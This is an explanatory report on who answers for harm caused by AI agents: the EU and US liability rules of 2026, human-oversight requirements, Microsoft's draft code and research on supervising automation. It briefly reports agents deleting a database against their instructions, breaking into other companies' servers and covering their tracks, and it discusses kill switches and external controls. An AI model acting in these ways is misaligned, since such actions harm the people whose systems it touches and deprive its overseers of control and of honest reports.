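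- The developer fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to produce.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction causes the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

If a case is so technical that the claimant would face excessive difficulty proving a defect or causation even after disclosure, showing that it is likely may be enough for a court to presume it. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. It may also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, though member states may restrict this defence. The defence matters for AI because a developer might argue that nobody yet knows how to detect a certain flaw in a neural network.

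The Directive also does not cover many of the losses that acting systems cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data they do not use professionally. Property used exclusively for business does not count, nor does purely financial loss. The pharmacy's customer could claim for the illness, but the pharmacy could not claim for its database. Someone whose AI agent made a ruinous trade would have to claim under a contract or in negligence. A company could not claim under the Directive if another firm's agent broke into its servers.

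### The American bills of autumn 2026

The United States has no equivalent federal law, and the argument there turned to developers in the autumn of 2026. The Trump administration wanted to rely on existing liability law instead of new rules. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that creators should be "liable for what they build and generate". This fits Ferguson's preference for using existing government powers, but Bessent was referring to AI's creators, while under the first view liability falls mainly on those who deploy it.

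Existing law may not deliver what Bessent wants. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland it was unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for their instructions. State product liability law may offer one way to hold developers liable. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, a court in *Garcia v. Character.AI* allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed.

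Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the hacking statute. Hawley told the Senate hearing that agents are products and that people who make them recklessly should be responsible for the damage they cause, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes the bill's terms. An operator would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would face both if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking.

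The phrase "should have known" replaces the search for someone who intended the break-in with the question of what a competent developer would have realised. This is close to what Ayres and Balkin recommend. But a developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable, so the victim of a break-in that happened despite them would be no better off.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help that victim. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The pharmacy's customer is a third party because they bought medicine and never dealt with the AI company. The Hawley–Murphy bill would not help this customer, because the model had permission to enter the database and no hacking took place.

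Ohm's suggestion to the Senate falls between the two bills. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm proposed letting victims of AI hacking sue developers and deployers. Companies would be strictly liable, meaning liable even if they had taken care, only for serious physical injury or death.

Neither bill had got far in October. Hawley and Murphy announced theirs on 1 October. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, described it that day as introduced, but LaCasse wrote the next day that the senators had announced plans to introduce it. Trahan released hers as draft legislation on 7 October. On 2 December, Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still found essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

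An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would apply product liability to AI developers, making them liable for defective designs, missing warnings and broken express promises about safety. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* explains that a deployer would count as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. Without such a rule, a developer with more bargaining power than its customers could use its terms of service to pass liability back to them.

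### One loss under three rules

Suppose the pharmacy hires an AI agent to retire obsolete parts of its database, so the agent does need the power to delete columns. The pharmacy tries the agent on a copy for three months, and the maker tests it on thousands of other databases. The agent still mistakes the column that marks refrigerated medicines for an obsolete one and deletes it, and the customer's medical bills and lost wages come to $100,000.

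If experts agree that both companies followed good practice, a negligence claim fails and the customer receives nothing. But a jury could award the full $100,000 if a document showed that another pharmacy had reported the same error to the maker six months earlier and the maker had done nothing.

Product liability focuses on the product rather than the companies' conduct. In many American states, the customer would try to show that the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design. An expert might testify that the agent could have recorded which programs read each column for a week and so found that the warehouse relied on this one. If the jury accepts that this was practical, the maker pays $100,000. If no practical design would have caught the error, the claim fails, and the customer has spent a lot on experts. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*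 explains that the AI LEAD Act would make proof easier by letting a court infer a defect without evidence of a specific one.

A legislature could instead make the maker strictly liable for harm that its agents cause. The customer would then only have to prove that the agent's deletion caused the illness and that the illness cost $100,000. The maker would owe the money even if no other maker had a better design.

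The choice of rule also affects how many such systems a company deploys. Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that a negligence rule can make a company take due care without giving it a reason to limit a risky activity, because a careful company does not pay for the accidents that still happen. Under strict liability, it pays for those too. If running the agent unattended causes more harm than it saves in labour, a strictly liable maker has a financial reason to require approval or withdraw the feature, while a careful maker under a negligence rule can keep selling it.

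### Cost

Senator Cynthia Lummis raised the cost objection in 2025 when she proposed the RISE Act, a bill to limit developers' liability when professionals use their tools. In a statement quoted by PYMNTS, she argued that current rules expose developers to legal risk even when trained, licensed professionals use AI responsibly. Developers might raise their prices or refuse to sell to hospitals, and patients could lose a tool that would have prevented more errors than it caused.

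If 10,000 pharmacies use the agent and it causes ten accidents a year at $100,000 each, the harm totals $1 million a year. A strictly liable maker could cover that by charging each pharmacy an extra $100 a year. Under negligence, if everyone was careful, ten sick people would bear the same $1 million. Strict liability does not create this cost, although lawsuits and insurance add expenses of their own.

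Liability gives a maker too little reason to prevent a rare disaster if it could not pay for the damage. A company worth $1 billion, for example, cannot pay for $50 billion of damage. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes higher punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become uninsurable catastrophes, so that the company would pay for the risk it took while it still had the money. Courts would have to estimate how close a small accident came to becoming a catastrophe, and developers would dispute those estimates.

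Lummis's argument also assumes that a professional uses the tool responsibly. It is reasonable to protect the developer from liability when a doctor reviews each recommendation. If the system sends the prescription itself, the doctor may never see it, and that reason for protection no longer applies.

### Careless deployers

If the maker always pays, the pharmacy may stop being careful. Suppose a restricted login would cost the pharmacy $20 a year and prevent $80 of expected harm. If the maker pays for all the harm, the pharmacy saves $20 by leaving the agent with full access. Unless makers could tell careful customers from careless ones, they would have to charge the careful ones for the careless ones' accidents.

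Lawmakers can reduce this problem by keeping deployers liable for their own carelessness. The customer could collect the full $100,000 from the maker, which could then recover part of it from a pharmacy that ignored instructions. Roll Call reports that Hawley's plan would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The AI LEAD Act would apply to deployers that modify or intentionally misuse a system, but a pharmacy that merely grants too much access has done neither.

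The reply works only if someone can find out what the deployer did. A maker can check its own training records, but the pharmacy holds the evidence about its login settings. Makers might respond by refusing to let an agent run with full access, or by recording the permissions each customer grants. Either measure would give makers more control over deployment, which would strengthen the argument for holding them liable.

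### Open models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder case for this view. The developer cannot see who uses such a model, correct copies already downloaded, or switch it off. A user can remove the safeguards and connect the model to anything. 葉 reports that the senators also heard concerns about this, but that more than 70 companies had written to oppose a ban on open models, arguing that these models strengthen defence and improve transparency.

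Under strict liability for all harm, a university that released a useful model for free could owe millions for harm that resulted from a stranger's changes to it. The EU Directive avoids the clearest version of this result by exempting free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for the resulting defects. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and puts it back on the market is also liable as a manufacturer.

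These rules move liability to the person who last had meaningful control, which fits the argument from control better than a rule that always holds the original developer liable. They also give an injured person a company to sue when a business sells the modified model. They do little against an anonymous user who downloads a model, strips out its safeguards and runs it at home. The original developer may be in another country and may have released the model for free, so the victim could win the case and still have nobody to collect damages from.

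## The view that a human must keep the decision

A third view puts prevention first, because a victim may be unable to collect the money a court awards, and even full compensation arrives after the insulin has made someone ill. Its supporters hold that accountability depends on an identifiable person making the decision. They argue a system that can act should wait for that person's approval, or at least work under the supervision of someone who can stop it.

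### What a deciding person adds

Suppose the pharmacy's model must get the engineer's approval before it deletes anything. She may know about the warehouse and refuse. If she approves, investigators can later ask her what she saw, what she thought the column was for and why she agreed. The model can also produce an explanation of its command, but nobody can be sure that the explanation describes how the model arrived at it.

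Artzt and deVadoss argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that legal rules on authority, consent, negligence and record-keeping also assume human conduct. An organisation can normally explain an event by identifying who approved it, but if no person takes the decisive step, it is unclear who exercised judgment. The hacking cases of 2026 fit this argument. If an employee had approved each attempt to enter another company's systems, prosecutors could have examined what that employee knew and intended.

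The case for keeping the decision with a human is stronger when agents work in a chain. One agent at the pharmacy might list unused columns, a second might schedule their deletion and a third might carry it out. Artzt and deVadoss warn that later agents may treat an earlier agent's mistake as fact and turn it into an irreversible act. A person who reviews the deletion may be the first to ask whether the columns are unused.

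Supporters of this view would require human review at clear thresholds, not for every act. They would set a higher standard for decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and healthcare, and place legal duties on the organisation that chose to delegate. They would also require the responsible person to have enough information, authority and time to stop or correct an act before it does harm.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

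The European Union has made human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that its AI Act classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the developer must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it
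- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A separate article requires the deployer to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Under Article 14, a company can usually have a person supervise the AI instead of approving its actions, as long as that person is able to step in. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, where two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this requirement for some police, border and asylum work.

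These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Share trading and database maintenance are not on the list, and cars come under separate vehicle rules, so Article 14 would probably not have protected the pharmacy's customer even if it had been in force.

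### Microsoft's draft code and Nadella's emergency brake

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it builds itself. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that the draft would require a model never to resist correction or shutdown and to count any violation of the code as a failure. The second rule addresses the worry that a model will do something dangerous to finish its task. Under the draft, the model should leave the task unfinished instead.

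*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) describes Microsoft's rules for unattended work. Once the model reaches an agreed stopping condition, it may not continue or restart until someone renews its authorisation. It should have as little system access as possible and should tell a person about lasting operations before running them. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that any agents to which the model delegates work must operate under limits at least as strict and must obey instructions to shut down.

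At the pharmacy, a model that followed the draft would announce the deletion before carrying it out. But if it then went ahead unless the engineer objected, the outcome would again depend on whether she was at lunch.

The draft describes how Microsoft intends its models to behave. Microsoft was not using it in training when it opened a six-week consultation. It planned a revised version for the end of the year, to guide models from 2027. Hennis points out that the draft does not change legal or contractual duties, and that businesses building on the models remain responsible for using them appropriately. A model can also break a rule it has learned, as the coding agent at PocketOS did when it deleted a database against its written instructions.

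Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made an argument on 10 October that relies less on the model's obedience. Constantin (2026) reports in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* that he wants companies to treat every advanced model as an insider risk, like an employee with access to important systems who might make a mistake or fall under an attacker's influence. Companies already limit what such employees can reach and log what they do. Nadella wants them to do the same for models, using controls outside the model, and to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it".

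One of those controls is what he calls an emergency brake, meaning that an authorised person should always be able to pause a model or shut it down in the middle of a task. He also wants tamper-proof records that people can read, and audits that do not depend on the model under review. He considers visible reasoning essential but insufficient, because nobody yet knows how to make a model's outputs reliably faithful. Reuters reported that the roughly 700 OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in had at times tried to cover their tracks, which is a recent reason to be cautious about a model's own account of its work.

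Being able to stop the model helps only if someone notices the problem in time. If the engineer stops it after the first table, she saves the other thirty-nine, but the column in the first is already gone. Stopping halfway can also cause damage. If the model has renamed a column in the database but has not yet updated the warehouse's software, the two no longer match, which is why the "safe state" in Article 14 matters.

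### How many errors get past the reviewer

A simple formula shows both why review is valuable and how it can fail:

**Harmful acts that get through = N × e × (1 − c)**

N is the number of acts, e is the share of acts that are harmful errors, and c is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Acts (N) | Error rate (e) | Share caught (c) | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
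|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 70% | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 70% | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 20% | 200 | 40 | 160 |

The first row supports human review, which cuts the number of errors that take effect from 20 to six. In the last row the model is just as accurate, but almost 27 times as many errors get through. Part of the increase comes from there being ten times as many acts, and the rest comes from the reviewer catching a smaller share of the errors.

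She might well catch fewer because of the volume. If she only reviews commands, 40 hours a week, she has 2 minutes 24 seconds for each of 1,000 commands but about 14 seconds for each of 10,000, which is hardly enough to find out what a column is for. To bring the total back down to six at that catch rate, the developer would have to cut the model's error rate from 2 percent to 0.075 percent.

Review at thresholds is one solution. Suppose only 200 of the 10,000 commands delete data, and the engineer reviews only those, with 12 minutes for each. At the same 2 percent error rate, four of the deletions are wrong, and if she catches 70 percent of errors, one or two get through. Nobody checks the other 9,800 commands, so all 196 of their errors take effect. The pharmacy can accept this if those errors are easy to repair. It also needs a reliable way to sort the commands that does not depend on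 the model to identify the dangerous ones.

The formula gives an average, which can hide a run of identical mistakes. If the engineer does not know that the warehouse uses a certain kind of column, she will probably approve deleting it from all forty tables. The formula also leaves out the harm of rejecting good commands. A reviewer who refused everything would catch every error but make the model useless.

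### Overseeing agents that can change things

For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten specialists in AI governance and related fields at companies expanding their use of agents, and drew on a survey of 370 executives involved in governing AI. Both work at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software and so benefits from concern about the subject.

The specialists were particularly worried about chain reactions between agents. A company's agent might deal with an outside agent that connects to others without authorisation. If a failing agent has write access, the permission to change data or settings, it can do harm that nobody can roll back. One specialist insisted that if an agent is going to change the settings on machinery, "there has to be a human validation". Others feared that agents would keep giving themselves tasks with no clear owner to shut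 them down, and one asked where the kill switch was in a chain of agents.

The specialists also said that deployers struggle to oversee every agent and its decisions. Some companies have thousands of agents, many of them built by employees without technical training. An agent usually runs with the access of whoever created it. In a hospital, someone with access to patient records can build an agent and share it with a colleague who lacks that access. The colleague can then reach the records through the agent. A supervisor may not know which agents exist or what each can change. Almost all the specialists wanted to begin with an inventory of agents.

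In the survey, 80.2 percent of executives rated automatic safeguards that block an agent when it breaks a policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1 percent said the same of audit trails. Elsayed and Jones report only that 40 percent rated human oversight of high-impact decisions as highly critical. That figure excludes executives who rated it "critical", so it does not show that executives care less about human oversight. The results suggest that many executives want both technical limits and human oversight.

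### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a danger of keeping a person only nominally in charge. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

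One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. They cut back the emergency cooling, and many early accounts blamed them, although the panel had misled them.

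The engineer with 14 seconds for each command could end up in the same position. The log records her name, the time and her approval, but not that she had no realistic chance of discovering what the column did. The pharmacy and the developer can both point to her approval, which makes it easier to find a person to blame and may make it harder to find the cause.

Ben Green makes a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and found two main flaws. People mostly cannot perform the oversight the policies expect. The policies also legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer objections to an algorithm by promising that an official will have the final say.

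Human review could do harm if it leads an organization to accept a less accurate model. Suppose the pharmacy would refuse to run a model with a 4 percent error rate unattended, but accepts it because an engineer will review the commands. Out of 10,000 commands, 400 will be wrong. If she catches 20 percent of those, she stops 80 and the other 320 cause harm. A model with a 2 percent error rate would cause 200 harmful acts without any reviewer.

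Much of Green's evidence comes from advisory systems, such as risk scores for judges, where nothing happens until a person acts. Someone supervising a system that can act often has less time than a judge, so Green's first criticism probably applies even more strongly to supervision.

Supporters of human oversight reply that a badly designed arrangement is a reason to redesign it. Someone who has 14 seconds for each command needs fewer commands, better information about each one and the authority to refuse without justifying the delay. Artzt and deVadoss make a similar argument when they dismiss a merely theoretical power to intervene. Article 14 also partly addresses Elish's objection, since it makes the developer responsible for building a system that people can oversee.

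This is a good reply wherever a company can show that the redesign works. The pharmacy could slip known errors into the engineer's queue, with no connection to the live database, and count how many she rejects. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. Green would also require agencies to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, as well as to justify using an algorithm at all and obtain democratic approval before adopting it. The remaining disagreement is over whether a company may run the system while it improves the review, since Green would require the evidence first.

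But some arrangements may be impossible to fix. No screen layout will give a person time to approve thousands of orders a second, and training may not keep a driver alert through hours of uneventful motorway driving.

### Seven premises

Human oversight can therefore secure accountability only under certain conditions. The case for it needs seven premises, some about the reviewer and others about the system or the people around it:

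1. **There is time to review.** The person must be able to understand an act and stop it before it does harm.
2. **The reviewer attends and can judge independently.** She needs to be looking, and to have some basis for disagreement besides the system's own account. US regulators apply a related test to medical software, which asks whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation.
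3. **A good record as adviser predicts a good record as actor.** Companies often relax approval after people have accepted a system's recommendations for a while. That record may include errors that reviewers quietly corrected.
4. **Someone can undo a wrong act.** Supervision and later audits often find an error after it has taken effect, so they protect people only if a remedy still exists.
5. **Investigators can trace an error to a decision.** Otherwise a named decision-maker explains nothing, and the company cannot tell what to fix.
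6. **Whoever answers had real control.** Without this, the person in charge is a moral crumple zone.
7. **Users trust the system less when it does worse.** People decide how closely to check a system partly by how far they trust it. If their trust stays high as errors increase, they will not check more closely when they need to.

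## Does a supervising person catch the errors? Autopilots and driver assistance

For decades, pilots and drivers have supervised machines that act by themselves, and investigators have studied many of the cases where this went badly. Their findings are relevant to the first two premises, time and attention.

### Why watching is harder than doing

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervising an automatic process can be harder than running it. She wrote mainly about industrial plants where engineers had automated normal running and left the operator to watch for trouble and take over when it came.

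An experienced operator changes a setting with few movements, and the process moves smoothly to its new level. A beginner overshoots, and the process swings back and forth around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent months watching may perform like a beginner when he has to step in. Something is probably wrong at that moment, which calls for more skill than usual. He also lacks a feel for the current state of the process. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get that feel, but an operator responding to an alarm has to act on whatever he can read off the panel.

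Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments as evidence that it is "impossible" for even a highly motivated person to watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That is too strong, because Mackworth's observers missed more signals as time went on but still caught many. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She concluded that an alarm has to do the monitoring, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm fails.

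Even an alert operator may be unable to judge the decisions he is supervising. A company installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so Bainbridge called checking its decisions as it makes them "an impossible task" for a person.

Some of her advice applies directly to AI. An automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until nobody can control it, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She thought failures that unfold in seconds needed an automatic response, and that if engineers could not provide a reliable one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant. She also warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. The pharmacy could have this problem if it slips known errors into the engineer's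 queue without telling the engineer afterwards which ones were tests.

### What experiments found

Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a condition as more automated if it automated a later stage of the task, in the four-stage scheme of Parasuraman and colleagues, or automated a stage more fully. The experiments used very different measures, so they ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. Tau is +1 if a measure always rises with automation, −1 if it always falls, and around 0 if it does neither consistently.

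| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Operators' rating of their own workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness, or knowing what is going on | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved results on ordinary runs and made people worse at taking over. The workload result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, while the other three met it. The figures describe how consistently a measure rose or fell, so a tau of −0.34 does not mean 34 percent more errors. The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students, who may not respond to a breakdown as professionals would.

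The pattern was stronger in six experiments that moved from automation that analyses information to automation that selects an action. The average was +0.68 for ordinary performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. The −0.90 is large but uncertain, because the results for individual experiments suggest that it comes from only two of the six.

On this evidence, some of the damage to a person's ability to take over happens once a system starts selecting actions, while it is still an adviser. A system that tells the pharmacy's engineer to delete a column has already selected the action, even if she types the command herself.

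*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) tested a case closer to the step from recommending to executing. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified a target, and the pilot controlled the weapon's release. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation, and the paper recommends leaving the release to them. Faster responses are not necessarily better decisions, but the result supports having a person approve actions rather than only supervise them, since approving gives the person something to do.

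Researchers disagree about how well such experiments predict performance in a real control room. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so data from one task cannot reliably predict performance in another. Their later paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), reports that the expected trade-off did not appear in a nuclear plant simulator. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), Wickens defends the trade-off model, which he helped develop, and argues that revising it can answer some objections to its use in design. The laboratory evidence therefore gives good reason to expect trouble when a supervisor has to take over, but not to assume it in every workplace.

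### Mode confusion

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit the seawall in front of a runway at San Francisco, and three of the 307 people on board died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published its report the following year. The plane was too high on its approach, and the pilot tried to bring it down:

1. He selected an autopilot mode that he expected to help the plane descend. The crew had already set a higher altitude in case they had to abandon the landing, so the plane began to climb towards it.
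2. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
3. In that mode, pulling the levers back put the autothrottle, which normally maintains speed, into "hold". It remained on but no longer controlled the speed.
4. The crew expected it to keep the plane at about 137 knots. The speed fell to about 103, and by the time they tried to climb away the plane was too low and too slow.

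This is mode confusion, in which a person believes the automation is doing something it is not. The NTSB faulted the crew for not monitoring the airspeed. It also cited as contributing factors the complexity of the automation and the inadequate explanation of it in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training. The pilot was wrong about the autothrottle's mode, and thinking harder about it would not have helped him, but the airspeed display would have shown him the problem.

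Drivers can make the same mistake. Tesla's Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control that adjusts to traffic. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) identifies 55 crashes in which the driver had apparently turned the wheel and switched off the automatic steering without realising it, while the cruise control kept the car moving. Forty-three of these crashes happened less than five seconds later.

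### Hazards in plain sight

In March 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot steered out of its lane in Mountain View, California, and into a highway barrier, killing the driver. The NTSB concluded in 2020 that a game on his phone had probably distracted him. It also found that Tesla monitored drivers ineffectively. The system measured attention by the force of drivers' hands on the wheel, which is a poor indicator of where they are looking.

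NHTSA, the US road safety agency, looked for a pattern in 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. It set aside 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or relevant, or the evidence was inconclusive. In 211 of the others, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and 13 of those crashes were fatal.

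For 109 of these frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. In 59 it was visible for at least five seconds, during which a car at 65 miles an hour covers about 145 metres. In only eight was it visible for less than two seconds. Data on the driver's reaction existed for 135 incidents, and in 82 percent of them the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

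So the drivers usually had time to react but were not paying attention. But when a hazard is visible for five seconds, a supervisor has less than five seconds to act. Someone driving by hand brakes when she sees a stopped fire engine, while someone supervising also has to decide that the car is not about to brake by itself, and waiting to find out leaves her less time to brake.

The system may give her little help with that decision. Fortune (2022) reported, citing NHTSA documents, that in 16 crashes into emergency vehicles and trucks with warning signs, Autopilot gave up control an average of less than a second before impact. The cars issued collision alerts in most of these crashes, but only just before impact. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, by contrast, gives the person in a self-driving car a set period to respond.

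NHTSA attributed the inattention partly to Tesla's product. Drivers had crashed while satisfying Tesla's checks on their engagement. The car also resisted when drivers tried to adjust the steering, and switched automatic steering off if they persisted. The competing systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. The agency thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged too much trust, and it called Tesla an outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that did so much of the driving. In terms of Elish's crumple zone, these drivers could have avoided many of the crashes, but the product made them less likely to do so.

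A driver who brakes in time usually leaves no crash report, so NHTSA's crash figures are not enough to calculate *c*, the share of errors that a reviewer catches. Drivers may have caught hundreds of mistakes for every one that led to a reported crash, or only a few.

### The recall and what followed

Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023, after discussions with the regulator, NHTSA. In its recall report, Tesla conceded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, but also stated that the driver is the operator and is responsible for the car's movement. The remedy was a software update. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) describes larger alerts, placed closer to the driver's line of sight on some models, and a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

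Four months later, after crashes involving updated cars, the agency began investigating whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. PropertyCasualty360 reports that NHTSA's tests detected no change in when the sequence of warnings began after the update. If so, a bigger alert might be easier to notice, but it would not give a distracted driver more time to react.

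By the end of 2025, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is unusually complete for a recall, but the figure doesn't measure whether drivers now watch the road.

Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also drives on city streets but still requires constant supervision. It relies on cameras and is supposed to warn the driver when glare, fog or dust impairs them. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either did not detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis indicated that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

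In March 2026 the agency upgraded this investigation to cover an estimated 3,203,754 cars, a step that typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA's letter to Tesla that July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), raised the possibility that the drivers did not know that the system had reached its limits or that they needed to intervene. The agency was also examining a 2024 change that turned FSD's degraded-performance warning from red to yellow and removed its sound, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026).

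These crashes raise a different problem from the phone game in Mountain View. A driver who is watching the road can see the fog but cannot tell how badly it affects the cameras, so she may not know that the car has stopped detecting the vehicle ahead.

NHTSA opened a separate investigation in October 2025 into FSD running red lights and driving the wrong way, with 58 reports, 14 crashes and 23 injured people, according to Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). Lambert's *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (2026) and *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (2026) reported two deaths in crashes where Tesla's data showed that driver assistance was on. Popa's *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (2026) described two more fatal crashes, involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes for reasons Tesla had redacted.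 Evidence that a system was engaged does not establish what caused a crash or whether the driver could have prevented it, and the redactions make both harder for outsiders to judge.

Tesla has begun to remove the supervising person. On 3 September 2026 it started commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The safety of the ride depends on the system and any remote support Tesla provides, and no longer on the attention of the person inside.

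### Can a car keep its driver attentive?

If inattention is partly a design problem, better driver monitoring should help. In March 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US car insurers, rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems, including driver monitoring and how quickly alerts escalate. It rated one system acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, so most of the evidence about inattentive drivers comes from cars that did little to keep them attentive.

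Later that year IIHS published a study in which 14 volunteers each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders to pay attention. They usually responded within a few seconds by moving the wheel, and the reminders rarely escalated. This is evidence that alerts change behaviour. But the drivers also learned the timing of the reminders and fitted other activities between them, so they got better at responding to the reminders without necessarily paying more attention to the road.

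A camera aimed at the driver's face is harder to fool than a steering-wheel sensor, but it can't detect whether she is thinking about what she sees. Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and uses a camera to check that they are looking ahead. In January 2025 NHTSA upgraded an investigation of about 129,000 Fords after fatal crashes in which cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night. The wider research is less consistent than these crashes might suggest. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe some earlier studies that reported far more glances away from the road under partial automation and others that reported mental workloads similar to ordinary driving.

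IIHS and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported in July 2024 that they had found little evidence in crash and insurance records for Nissan and BMW cars that partial automation prevents crashes. If it did, manufacturers could argue that drivers' lapses of attention matter less. Automatic emergency braking, by contrast, has a good record. It reverses the roles, so the person drives and the machine does the monitoring for rare events that a person would find boring.

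Tesla's own figures look much better. For the third quarter of 2024, it reported one crash per 7.08 million miles with Autopilot in use and one per 1.29 million miles without it. Tesla counts a crash against Autopilot if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, so a last-second handover to the driver does not remove the crash from the statistics.

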